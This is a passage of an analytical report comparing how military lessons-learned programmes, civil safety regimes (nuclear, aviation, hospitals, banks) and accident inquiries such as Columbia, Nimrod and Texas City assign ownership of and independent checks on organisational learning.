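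Many of their staff and functions moved to a new Transformation Integration Directorate within the Combined Arms Command. One part of the directorate combines lessons management with work on command and control, according to Stenson (2026) in *Combined Arms Command to inactivate Mission Command Center of Excellence*. The 2022 regulation gives the Center's director 21 duties, from chairing the council of colonels to running the Army's archive of lessons, but neither Stenson nor the Army's July announcement identifies who takes them over.

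*Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate* (Woode, 2026) explains the reasons for the change. The directorate handles problems that involve several of the Army's specialisms. Its acting director, Paul Reese, told Woode that the Army now has the "complete life cycle of observation, change and assessment under one organization". The people who identify a lesson can work out what has to change, help to make the change and then measure whether the gap has closed.

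This addresses a weakness of the old arrangement, in which a finding passed through many offices. A single directorate can now follow a lesson from beginning to end, which is much of an owner's job. The directorate also works for a three-star general, who in Reese's view can settle questions of doctrine, training and organisation that the two-star centres below cannot settle among themselves.

This arrangement sacrifices independence, because a directorate that designs a remedy and then measures whether it worked is assessing its own judgement. Levitt and March would expect the directorate to blame a disappointing result on units not applying the remedy properly. Separate teams inside the directorate might guard against this, but they would share a director and a budget.

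Reese expects the full results to take a year or two. He said one of the first signs of success will be how much faster the directorate can recommend changes to the commanding general. Faster recommendations would be useful, but the general still has to act on them, and the directorate could speed them up without units changing what they do.

### Lessons that cross the armed services

A remedy that involves the Army and the Navy needs an authority above both. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* is based on the legal duty of the chairman, the most senior American officer, to set policies for gathering, developing and spreading joint lessons. The programme has five phases: discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. Evaluation, the final check, is a separate phase after a problem has been resolved and before the lesson is spread more widely.

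The chairman's duty concerns policy for the programme. American law does not let the chairman command any of the armed forces, so the person responsible for joint lessons cannot order a service to adopt one. The chairman can advise the president and the secretary of defence, who can give such an order, or persuade the services to agree. Although the chairman is the country's highest-ranking officer, he or she must rely on advice and persuasion as a lessons officer does, but with far better access to decision-makers.

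The Canadian army runs its lessons work from a centre in Kingston, Ontario, and the air force runs its own from its warfare centre at Trenton. The commander of each service can set priorities and order changes within that service, but has no authority over the other. The civilian and military pair proposed by Chuka and Neill would be responsible for changes that bind both.

### What the rules share and where they differ

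The table sets out the formal position in the three systems with the clearest rules.

| System | Who sets priorities | Who can order a change across branches | Who confirms the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's military commands | Commanders | A tasking authority chosen for each lesson | The tasking authority, with an independent expert when time allows |
| US Army, under the 2022 regulation | The deputy chief of staff for operations, plans and training | A steering committee of generals resolves the problem | The deputy chief of staff monitors progress, with no separate tester |
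| US joint programme | The chairman, through policy | The president or secretary of defence | A separate evaluation phase |

In all three sets of rules, senior people choose the priorities and lessons staff run the process. None lets a lessons office overrule a commander who would rather leave a problem alone. These large organisations have in effect judged that line management should keep the power to order changes. They are weaker evidence than three independent examples would be, because the Army's regulation exists partly to implement the joint programme, and NATO and American officers work closely together. Armed forces are also built on command, so they may never have seriously considered giving that power to anyone else.

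The systems differ mainly in how they find someone with enough authority. NATO chooses a decision-maker to suit each lesson. This works well if the analysts choose correctly and that body accepts the job, but it leaves nobody answerable for lessons in general. Two headquarters could each deal properly with their own lessons while a problem common to both went unnoticed, unless someone at the JALLC spotted the pattern in the portal. The US Army sent hard cases to a standing committee, which could see patterns across the whole force. Its weaknesses were that its members came from commands with their own budgets to protect, and that the regulation left its procedures to a separate pamphlet.

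Both systems are better set up to order a change than to find out whether it worked. In NATO, the body that approved the remedy also decides how much proof to require that it worked, and it has little reason to look hard for evidence that it chose badly. The 2022 regulation requires someone to monitor whether changes happen, but this will not show whether a change that units made as ordered did any good.

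Neither system sets a date for revisiting a lesson once its entry is closed. NATO recommends regular reviews of its "best practices", the methods it wants everyone to copy, because these can become obsolete. However, the handbook does not assign the reviews to anyone.

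## Civil rules: nuclear power, aviation, hospitals and banks

A commander who neglects a lesson answers mainly to other commanders. Companies that run reactors, airlines or banks also answer to a regulator that can inspect them, fine them and, as a last resort, revoke their licence. Civil rules can therefore put outside pressure on whoever owns the learning, but they differ considerably on who that should be.

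### Nuclear operators and INPO

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires operators to find and correct faults promptly. For significant faults, federal quality rules also require operators to determine the cause, prevent a repeat and report to "appropriate levels of management", but do not specify which manager.

Operators meet this requirement through a corrective action programme. If a technician reports a leaking valve, for example, a group of managers from across the plant grades the report by its importance to safety and assigns it to one department, whose manager owns the corrective action. A small leak may need only a repair, but for a serious fault a trained team looks for the root cause and senior managers review its work. The programme also covers events at other plants. Specialists read reports from the NRC, equipment makers and other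 operators, and open their own report if the same thing could happen at their plant.

Each problem thus gets one owner, chosen by people with an overview of the whole plant. The drawback is that a plant can generate thousands of reports a year, most of them about minor problems. *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*, a bulletin from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, is meant to remove some of the paperwork.

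The industry also has its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO says the electricity companies founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, to promote safety and reliability. It circulates reports of events, accredits training, and sends teams that include staff from other companies to evaluate each plant about every two years.

INPO cannot order a plant to do anything, but it gives its findings and a grade to the operator's chief executive, who can. A poor grade embarrasses the chief executive in front of the heads of other companies and can raise the plant's insurance premiums. INPO keeps the evaluations confidential so that staff will speak freely, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how often plants act on the findings.

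NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* treats four decades of improving plant performance as proof of INPO's influence. This is weak proof, partly because NEI speaks for the industry and partly because the NRC also changed its practices after the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* recounts that the NRC sent warnings to plants faster and lowered its threshold for sharing information about an event. It is hard to separate the effect of these changes from INPO's.

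The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, but they are inspecting less. In 2025 the agency steered inspectors towards the minimum number of checks under each procedure, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The commissioners who head the NRC approved further revisions in March 2026 for "greater efficiency and effectiveness" (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). NRC staff had estimated that these would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. The operators and INPO, which the operators fund, will do more of the checking.

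### The NRC's programme for its own lessons

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten deep into the steel head of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had missed the problem. Its task force made 51 recommendations to the agency, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's summary. The task force also noticed that earlier lessons-learned reports had raised similar issues.

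A second team investigated why, and its findings appear in the directive that followed, NRC's *Lessons-Learned Program* (2006). Staff had reversed some changes that worked at first and had marked others as closed before finishing them. The agency had no central tracking system, did not check whether changes had worked, and relied on line offices to close actions, which they did badly.

Before anyone can close a lesson, the directive requires the programme manager to make sure a later review of its effects is scheduled. NATO's handbook and the US Army's regulation lack this safeguard.

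The owner is the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official, who appoints the programme manager and an oversight board of senior managers. When the board accepts a lesson, the executive director assigns it to a lead office, which finds the root cause and writes a plan. The plan must estimate the money and people required and explain how the agency will stop anyone from quietly undoing the change later. The board approves the plan and, when the work is finished, decides whether to close the lesson. A board member from the lead office takes no part in either decision.

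The later review is less independent because the lead office examines whether its own remedy worked. Under the directive, the office need only consider how independent the reviewer should be. The programme manager then gives the board a separate assessment of the result.

In *Lessons-Learned Oversight Board*, Reyes (2006) named the board's first five members. Four came from the offices for research, nuclear materials, security and incident response, and reactor regulation, and the fifth represented the NRC's regions. Jim Wiggins of the research office chaired the board. By 2009 it consisted of deputy directors from six offices and a regional representative. Members could get things done in their own offices, which a lessons officer usually cannot, but they also helped run the practices that a lesson might criticise.

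The programme faded quickly. Dingbaum (2009) reviewed it for the agency's internal watchdog, the inspector general, in *Audit of NRC's Management Directive 6.8, Lessons Learned Program*. In less than three years the executive director had passed primary oversight to the research office. Five people had been programme manager, none for as long as a year and one for only two months. The auditors interviewed 24 staff whom the executive director's office had named as programme contacts, and 92% knew little about the programme. The board had adopted four lessons, but no current or former member could name all four. A database for sharing the lessons had cost about $342,000 and had been ready since November 2008, but the agency had not put it into general use.

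Three of the four lessons were about non-technical matters, such as computer contracts and medical emergencies, but no non-technical office had a seat on the board.

Dingbaum's audit tested staff awareness of the programme more than its results. Staff could follow a better emergency procedure without knowing that the programme had produced it. Still, the NRC had created the programme because earlier remedies did not last, and within three years its own managers were losing interest in it.

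The directive deliberately sets a high threshold to keep senior managers focused on the most important lessons. The four lessons in almost three years suggest that few items meet it. The commissioners agreed to receive yearly reports from August 2008, according to NRC (2008), and the board's chairman was still sending them in 2013 (West, 2013, *Annual Review of the Lessons-Learned Program*). In *Lessons Learned Program*, a letter from the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2015) complained that the latest report covered only seven documents. Two came from the inspector general, who had published 19 audits in roughly the same period.

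The programme survived until at least the summer of 2026. NRC's *Volume 6*, a list of directives, gives the 2006 text as active, but this is weak evidence because an inspector general's audit found that the NRC generally failed to keep its directives up to date. NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2026 Commission Papers* (2026) is better evidence. It lists a decision of 31 July on the programme's annual review, and the agency released a voting record, *Annual Review of the Lessons-Learned Program* (2026), the same day. West's review in 2013 had gone to the commissioners for information only, so a vote suggests that this time the staff wanted a decision. The list does not give the outcome, and the commissioners may have kept, altered or ended the programme.

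### Aviation: the accountable executive

Aviation rules specify the owner more exactly. Annex 19, the safety management standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, covers airlines, manufacturers and other aviation companies. Each must identify an accountable executive, one person who is responsible for whether the company's safety management system works, whatever their other duties. The system covers reporting hazards, judging risks, choosing remedies and monitoring whether those remedies work.

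In the American version, Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, the accountable executive has final authority over the operations that the company's certificate allows, and controls the money and staff they need. A company therefore cannot comply by giving the title to a middle manager with no budget. The executive must also regularly review safety performance and direct action where it is poor.

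Annex 19 gives the safety manager a different job, which is to set up the safety management system and keep it running. The American rule gives this work to managers whom the accountable executive appoints. They help staff identify hazards, and they monitor whether the remedies work and report to the executive on what needs to improve. They do not have to control any money, and they depend on the goodwill of the executive, whose performance they are in effect reporting on.

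This division would have helped in the invented example, where three departments each controlled part of the remedy. One executive would have been accountable for the contract, the training and the release date. But she would still have needed someone to tell her that the three were connected, and Boeing's experience suggests that getting this information to an executive can be harder than making one accountable.

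Boeing adopted a safety management system voluntarily, when the American rule covered airlines but not manufacturers. After the two 737 Max crashes, Congress ordered a review of the company's safety culture by a panel of experts from government, industry, labour unions and universities. In its February 2024 report, the panel found that Boeing's written procedures reflected the ICAO and American frameworks, but many employees it interviewed could not explain the system's purpose or their part in it. The panel described a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. It also found that employees were unsure which channel to use to report a concern and doubted that they could do so without retaliation.

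The panel reviewed a culture rather than an accident, so it could not show that a better system would have prevented any particular failure. The National Transportation Safety Board came closer to showing this in June 2025, when it concluded its inquiry into the fuselage panel that blew off a 737 Max in January 2024. Factory workers had removed the fuselage panel for a repair, and nobody had made the record that would have prompted a check of its bolts when it was reinstalled. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of such removals. It also judged that the company's voluntary safety management system had been inadequate in the two years before the accident and had not identified risks of this kind in advance.

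The board also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, for failing to stop Boeing's repeated breaches of its own rules on removing parts. Outside enforcement depends on the regulator's ability to see that separate lapses belong to one problem. The FAA extended Part 5 to large manufacturers in 2024, with a deadline in 2027, so Boeing's record up to the accident is evidence about a voluntary system, and a compulsory one might do better.

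### Hospitals: local ownership and national recommendations

NHS England, the national body for the English health service, introduced its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in 2022. The old rules required hospitals to investigate every incident above a set severity. Now each NHS trust, which runs one or more hospitals, writes a plan setting out which incidents it expects to learn most from. It can then investigate those in depth and use quicker methods for the rest.

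The trust's board is accountable for all this, and one executive director leads on its behalf. That director must make sure the trust meets national standards for responding to incidents and check the quality of the reports. Nobody may lead the response to an incident if they were involved in it or directly manage someone who was. Guidance issued with the framework separates the analysis from the remedy. Investigators describe what needs to improve, and then people who know the work develop "safety actions", each with an owner and a way to measure whether it works.

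This is close to the division between analyst and change authority that Chuka and Neill proposed, but at the scale of a hospital. It should suit lessons that one trust can act on. For instance, the executive lead can get a ward and a laundry to agree on a delivery schedule. But a trust cannot redesign a drug's packaging or change how a national computer system displays allergies.

Lessons of that kind usually depend on national recommendations, which HSSIB, the health services safety investigator, examined in *Recommendations but no action* (2024). Many national bodies issue recommendations without coordinating them, so hospitals receive more than they can carry out and get little help deciding which matter most. The bodies often don't work out what their recommendations would cost, and no one consistently monitors whether the recipients have acted. HSSIB issues recommendations itself, so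 it knows the problem well but may have some interest in seeing its own come first.

The only legal pressure HSSIB can put on an organisation that receives one of its recommendations is to require a written reply, by a deadline, stating what the organisation intends to do. It cannot compel the organisation to do it. In 2025 a government review by Penny Dash, who had earlier examined the hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, recommended moving HSSIB's work into that regulator. This would put investigators closer to people with enforcement powers, but staff may speak less freely to a body that also judges their hospital.

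### Banks: three lines

Banks divide the work among three groups, or lines. The first line is the managers whose business creates a risk, and they own both the risk and any remedy. The second is a risk function, which sets limits, monitors the managers and challenges them. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, protects a bank's risk managers and auditors (the second and third lines) from its business units (the first line). Its 2015 governance principles give the chief risk officer protections that most safety managers in other industries lack. The officer has direct access to the board and may not run any business line. The board should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal, and the bank should disclose a dismissal publicly.

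Internal audit provides the independent check that NATO recommends only when time allows. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' global standards, auditors must confirm that managers have carried out the actions they agreed to. If managers are late, the auditors ask why. The head of audit then considers whether senior management has in effect accepted a risk that is too large for the organisation, and can take the matter to the board. The auditors do not carry out the actions themselves, because they would then be checking their own work.

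Three groups can still miss the same fault. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many people lost access to their money. TSB had a risk function and an internal audit department. The failure was partly in how the bank checked that its main supplier was ready. Five years later, a British regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed this supplier adequately.

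The regulator could fine him personally because British banks must state in writing what their senior managers are responsible for. If a manager's area breaks the rules, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This gives managers a strong reason to act on warnings, but it may also give them a reason to keep warnings off the record, as with Shell's threat to dismiss managers in the Korean shipyard.

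### Authority, independence and enforcement compared

| Field | Who owns the remedy | Who checks it | Who can apply outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | The manager of the department that receives the report | Senior plant managers, INPO and NRC inspectors | The NRC, through fines and the licence |
| The NRC's own lessons | A lead office, under the executive director for operations | The oversight board, then the lead office itself | The commissioners; the inspector general can only recommend |
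| Aviation | The accountable executive | Safety managers who report to that executive | The national aviation regulator |
| English hospitals | The trust's board, through an executive lead | The trust itself, with local NHS oversight | The Care Quality Commission |
| Banks | The manager whose business creates the risk | The risk function and internal audit | Bank regulators, who in Britain can fine individuals |

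Aviation has the clearest rule on authority because whoever holds the title must control money and staff. A bank's first line works well for a fault inside one business, but a lesson that affects three businesses has three owners unless the chief executive intervenes. A nuclear plant avoids some of this problem by having a screening group of managers from across the site choose the owner. However, that group has no power over the company's head office, which may control the budget.

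Banks have the most independent checks, since their auditors report to the board and do not design the remedies they check. Aviation's accountable executive receives reports from subordinates. The NRC bars the lead office's representative from voting on whether to close a lesson, but then lets that office judge whether the remedy worked. These rules allow an organisation to combine an accountable executive with bank-style audit, and large airlines commonly have internal auditors.

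Outside pressure is strongest where the regulator can stop the business. An operator cannot run a reactor without a licence, but closing a large hospital would harm patients, so a threat to do so is seldom believable. The NRC enforces corrective action on operators, but nobody licenses the NRC. That may help explain why its own corrective action programme lost momentum, although Dingbaum did not compare it with an operator's.

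Any ranking of the four is doubtful because the industries differ. Nuclear operators tell one another about their failures partly because an accident at one plant threatens them all, as Three Mile Island did. Banks compete more directly, and hospitals treat patients already at risk from illness, so the same rule might produce different behaviour in each industry.

Rules also don't show whether the people they name know about their role and take it seriously. The NRC has groups of specialists who review reports from operating reactors. In 2025 NRC staff agreed with a recommendation that the agency systematically tell these specialists that they were members.

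A research reactor in Maryland had a corrective action programme, but after an incident there on 3 February 2021 damaged its fuel, investigators judged the programme ineffective and poorly implemented. In *NCNR Corrective Action Program Implementation*, a presentation about rebuilding the programme, Gahan (2023) says staff had come to see it as at best a paperwork exercise and at worst a way for management to punish them. The NRC has since made a working programme a condition of the reactor's licence. An inspector can confirm that the rebuilt programme has forms, meetings and named owners, but would have to ask staff whether they still expect to be punished for using it.

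## Accident inquiries: lessons that had no effective owner

After a fatal accident, investigators can read people's emails and ask them what they did with a warning, which few routine inspections do. Three inquiries examined accidents that killed 36 people in total: the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006. In each case, an earlier event had exposed much the same danger, and someone had the job of dealing with it.

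### Columbia and the foam strike of October 2002

Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows that foam had been falling off since the first shuttle flight in 1981, although the design rules forbade it. When a large piece came off in 1983, NASA repaired the damaged tiles and closed the matter without recording any fix to the foam.

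The clearest warning came in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last. A chunk of foam about a foot long broke off the fuel tank, struck one of the booster rockets and left a dent three inches deep. NASA's photographic analysts wanted managers to class this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required a specific NASA organisation to fix the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. NASA had given that label to every earlier foam loss it knew of from the same part of the tank.

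A meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme's manager, decided against the label. It instead gave the external tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. Managers then moved the deadline to a date after Columbia's planned return.

The tank project formally owned the lesson, but it could only study the foam and had no power to ground a shuttle. Dittemore's programme had that power, but it was also responsible for the schedule and was working towards a February 2004 launch date for a section of the space station. Ralph Roe, who worked in the programme at the time and later led an independent engineering centre at NASA, told Federal News Network that the October strike "should have been the perfect close call".

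Engineers who worried about the strike on Columbia asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but without the pictures the engineers could not show that the wing was damaged.

### Why NASA's safety staff could not force a change

NASA had received advice on this weakness 17 years earlier. The shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986 because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found eroded seals after previous flights, and managers had come to accept the erosion. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same pattern with the foam. Each safe landing made the damage look more normal, so managers counted the near misses as evidence of safety.

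The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. Its head would report to the administrator, who runs the agency. NASA set up the office within weeks but did not give it that authority. The space centres kept their own safety staff, who got much of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to oversee.

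Later reviewers raised the problem again. Congress's auditors called for central funding in 1990. A team of experts found in 1999 that the safety organisation was not independent enough, and another group reported in 2002 that no independent safety function could halt a critical part of a mission. Successive administrators had the rank to act on this advice, but none effectively owned it, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the funding had not changed.

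By 2003, one official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike on Columbia but, according to the accident investigation board, "simply listened and concurred". The formal review before each launch required the signatures of all the responsible parties, and the board concluded that this in effect left no one accountable.

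### The submarine programmes and the technical authority

The board looked for organisations that handled dangerous technology better and chose three, two of them in the US Navy. Naval Reactors is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, from design to disposal. SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme, began two months after the Thresher sank in 1963. It certifies that submarines can withstand and recover from flooding. The third was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch.

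In both naval programmes, the people who set the technical requirements are separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. A SUBSAFE programme manager who wants to relax a requirement needs approval from both the organisation that owns the requirement and another that verifies compliance. At Naval Reactors, the technical authority, made up of the engineers who own the requirements, is responsible for safety. The board contrasted this with leaving safety to an office that only monitors it.

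The director of Naval Reactors also serves for at least eight years, long enough to remember past incidents. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident, and NASA managers had recently attended the 143rd session of the course.

The Navy had operated reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, but the board could not separate the effect of independent authority from that of training, generous funding or a technology that changes more slowly than spacecraft. The Aerospace Corporation's figures have the same weakness. Launches that it verified failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches, but the two groups may have differed in their rockets and budgets as well as in who checked them.

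The board drew its main recommendation on ownership from these examples. NASA should create an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive a technical requirement, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which would have taken the October 2002 decision away from Dittemore's meeting. A separate recommendation gave the headquarters safety office direct command of the shuttle's safety staff, much as the Rogers Commission had wanted.

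### How NASA altered the arrangement

NASA first gave the authority to individuals. By May 2005, its chief engineer, Rex Geveden, had delegated his power to 44 experts who held formal "warrants" for particular systems or disciplines, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). Any employee with a technical concern was at most two steps away from him. A task group overseeing the shuttle's return to flight concluded, in a report carried by SpaceRef, that NASA had met the intent of the board's recommendations on management.

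The warrants did not last long. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority into the space centres' ordinary engineering departments. This put it closer to the people doing the work, though those departments also rely on big programmes for much of their work.

NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes the later version. Three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, are funded separately from the programmes. If a programme asks to waive one of their requirements, their answer is binding, though the programme can appeal or withdraw the request. On other decisions, a technical authority can only register a dissent. The programme manager must then tell more senior people before choosing to "proceed at risk" while they consider it. A dispute can go as far as the administrator.

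The foam loss breached a technical requirement, and an authority with these powers could have stopped Columbia's flight if it had treated the loss that way. The authority would have been weaker if managers had succeeded in describing the loss as a routine maintenance issue, as they did in 2002.

The arrangement was nearly twenty years old when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew in June 2024. The capsule had propulsion problems, and its two astronauts spent 286 days in space instead of the eight to ten they expected. NASA initially let the Commercial Crew Program, which oversees Starliner, investigate itself (Wattles, 2026, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*). *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) quotes staff who told a later, independent investigation that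 managers dismissed unwelcome views. One complained that after 11 months nobody in any organisation had been held accountable.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed pressure to make the programme succeed. The checks worked in part, since NASA refused to bring the astronauts home in Starliner even though this embarrassed the programme. But it had launched them in a spacecraft with technical problems that it did not fully understand. Despite formal independence, it was not safe to disagree, at least for the staff the investigators quoted.

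### Nimrod and its shared safety case

Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct in a part of the aircraft with no fire protection. The fault lay in the design and in later modifications, some of them decades old.

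In November 2004 a hot-air duct had ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call. A project team in the Ministry of Defence managed the Nimrod's support and was responsible for its airworthiness. The team treated the rupture mainly as a problem with one duct and did not examine the wider danger of hot pipes close to fuel.

The team was already supervising an exercise that should have found that danger. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, and the Nimrod's was under preparation from 2001 to 2005. Three organisations shared the work:

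- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer.
- The project team was supposed to examine what BAE delivered and complete the case. It delegated the task to a fairly junior member of staff and accepted work that it should have sent back.
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It endorsed the work without checking it properly.

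Each of the three could assume that another had found the serious problems, and all tended to believe that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be safe. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

The project team had considerable formal authority over airworthiness. But it worked in a logistics organisation that had to cut costs by a fifth, and years of mergers and outsourcing had scattered the people who once concentrated on airworthiness. A review team had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources and growing demands could endanger the Nimrod, but nobody senior enough to slow the cuts took responsibility for that warning.

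Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, five of them from the ministry and the armed forces. The Columbia board had also held individuals accountable, but more warily, warning that replacing them could leave everyone thinking the organisation's problems were solved.

### Duty holders and a separate regulator

Haddon-Cave recommended a simpler system with clear personal responsibility and an independent regulator. The defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, set out the government's response in the House of Commons in December 2009. The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists a military aviation authority, changes to the management of airworthiness and a different relationship with industry. Haddon-Cave praised the speed and thoroughness of the ministry's plan and said he looked forward to its full implementation.

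The Military Aviation Authority opened in April 2010. It writes the rules for military flying and audits whether people follow them. It is part of the Ministry of Defence, so it is less independent than a civil aviation regulator, but the commanders who run air operations do not control it.

The ministry also named duty holders, who are personally answerable for the risk to life from the flying under their command. They form a chain from the commander of an air station to the head of the service. A duty holder who thinks the risk is too high has to reduce it, refer it upwards or stop the flying. The role is similar to that of aviation's accountable executive, except that a station commander does not control the budget for the aircraft's design and support. He can ground an aircraft with a dangerous duct, but he has to persuade a project team and a manufacturer to redesign it.

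### Texas City and the lessons from Grangemouth

In 2000, BP had three serious incidents in two weeks at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland: a power failure, a burst steam pipe and a large fire. British safety regulators found that BP's managers had not noticed or corrected a decline in performance early enough. The regulators published their lessons in 2003. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) concluded that BP had not systematically applied those lessons to its other refineries.

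Texas City also had warnings. Workers used an old-fashioned drum and chimney that released surplus hydrocarbons straight into the air instead of burning them in a flare. This equipment had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and in six of them a cloud of flammable vapour formed at or near ground level. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, but managers chose a cheaper option. A study that year warned of a possible major incident at the site.

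On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower, and liquid poured out of the chimney. Its vapour exploded, killing 15 people in or near temporary office trailers and injuring 180.

The refinery's managers knew that the plant was in poor condition, and BP's decentralised structure made them responsible for its safety, but senior executives controlled the money for repairs. Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007) reports the Chemical Safety Board's finding that these executives had ordered major cuts without assessing how they would affect safety at the refinery.

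The figures executives watched gave them little reason to reconsider. BP's rate of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts, had been improving. Izundu reported in *Oil & Gas Journal* that a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

### From the Baker panel to a central safety function

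The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions) and to improve incident reporting. Baker's panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) recommended clear responsibility throughout line management and an independent monitor who would report to BP's board. It also wanted the board to publish its progress, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*. BP accepted the recommendations and appointed one of the panel's members as its independent expert.

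The simplest lesson from Texas City, to keep people in trailers away from dangerous units, spread well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged the industry to adopt it, and closed one of its urgent recommendations as acceptably completed in 2008. The board later noted that a refinery in Wisconsin had required blast-resistant trailers for contractors during major maintenance since 2013. An explosion there in 2018 killed nobody. The board had recommended this kind of measure because of Texas City, although the Wisconsin refinery had begun moving trailers off its site in the early 2000s.

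In 2009 the American workplace safety regulator proposed fining BP $87 million, mostly because it had not corrected hazards at its Texas City refinery that it had agreed to correct after the explosion there. BP disputed this and later settled much of the case.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill from a BP well. Baker's panel had examined only BP's American refineries. Someone at the top of BP had to decide whether its findings also applied to offshore drilling, and a strategic-level owner exists to make that sort of decision.

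That September, BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a new safety and operational risk function. Its specialists worked inside the business units but reported through their own chain to the function's head, Mark Bly, who reported to Dudley. They could audit operations anywhere in the company and intervene in technical work. BP already had a central safety and operations team, which Bly had led, so the main change was the new function's greater power. This closely resembles the strong centre that Hopkins recommends.

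### Stronger line responsibility, an independent authority or both

All three organisations ended up with some of each. The table compares who answers for a risk with who can refuse to accept it.

| Arrangement | Who answers for the risk | Who else can refuse | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, as the Columbia board proposed | The programme manager | A technical authority, over waivers, anomalies and readiness to launch | The administrator |
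| NASA's later version | The programme manager | Technical authorities, over waivers of their own requirements | More senior managers and technical authorities, then the administrator |
| British military flying after 2010 | The duty holder | The Military Aviation Authority, through its rules and approvals | Senior commanders and, above them, the ministry's leaders |
| BP after 2010 | The line manager | The safety and operational risk function | The chief executive |

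No independent body took over the whole job of learning in any of them. Line managers still make the changes, and the independent specialists' main power is to refuse.

Such a power suits a danger like the foam, because each launch was a chance to use it. It is less useful against slow decay. The Texas City refinery needed years of spending on maintenance, and there was no obvious day to shut it down. A safety specialist with that power could have closed a unit, but only executives could have funded a replacement for the chimney.

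Formal separation does not ensure that specialists will use their power to refuse. QinetiQ was a separate company, yet it did not seriously challenge BAE's work. The engineers at Naval Reactors have a stronger reason to object, because they would have to defend any decision to relax a requirement.

### Hindsight and the missing comparisons

Investigators know after an accident which warning mattered, but before the Columbia accident NASA was tracking 5,396 shuttle hazards and had granted waivers for 3,233 of the most serious. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate Challenger, compared launching shuttles with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that the comparison was possible only in hindsight, because each decision had seemed correct to the people making it. An inquiry can establish from documents who received a warning and what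 they did next. It has weaker grounds for claiming that a different owner would have picked that warning out of thousands.

Five of the seven known losses of foam from the same part of the tank had happened on Columbia's flights, which at first looked suspicious. The board then realised that Columbia had carried a suitable camera on more of its flights than the other shuttles had, so people had seen more of its losses. Accident inquiries have a similar sampling bias, because governments set them up after disasters. If four in five organisations doing dangerous work let line managers pay for their safety staff, investigators would find this arrangement in about four in five accidents even if it made no difference to safety. To learn whether it does, someone would have to study organisations with the same structure that had no accident.

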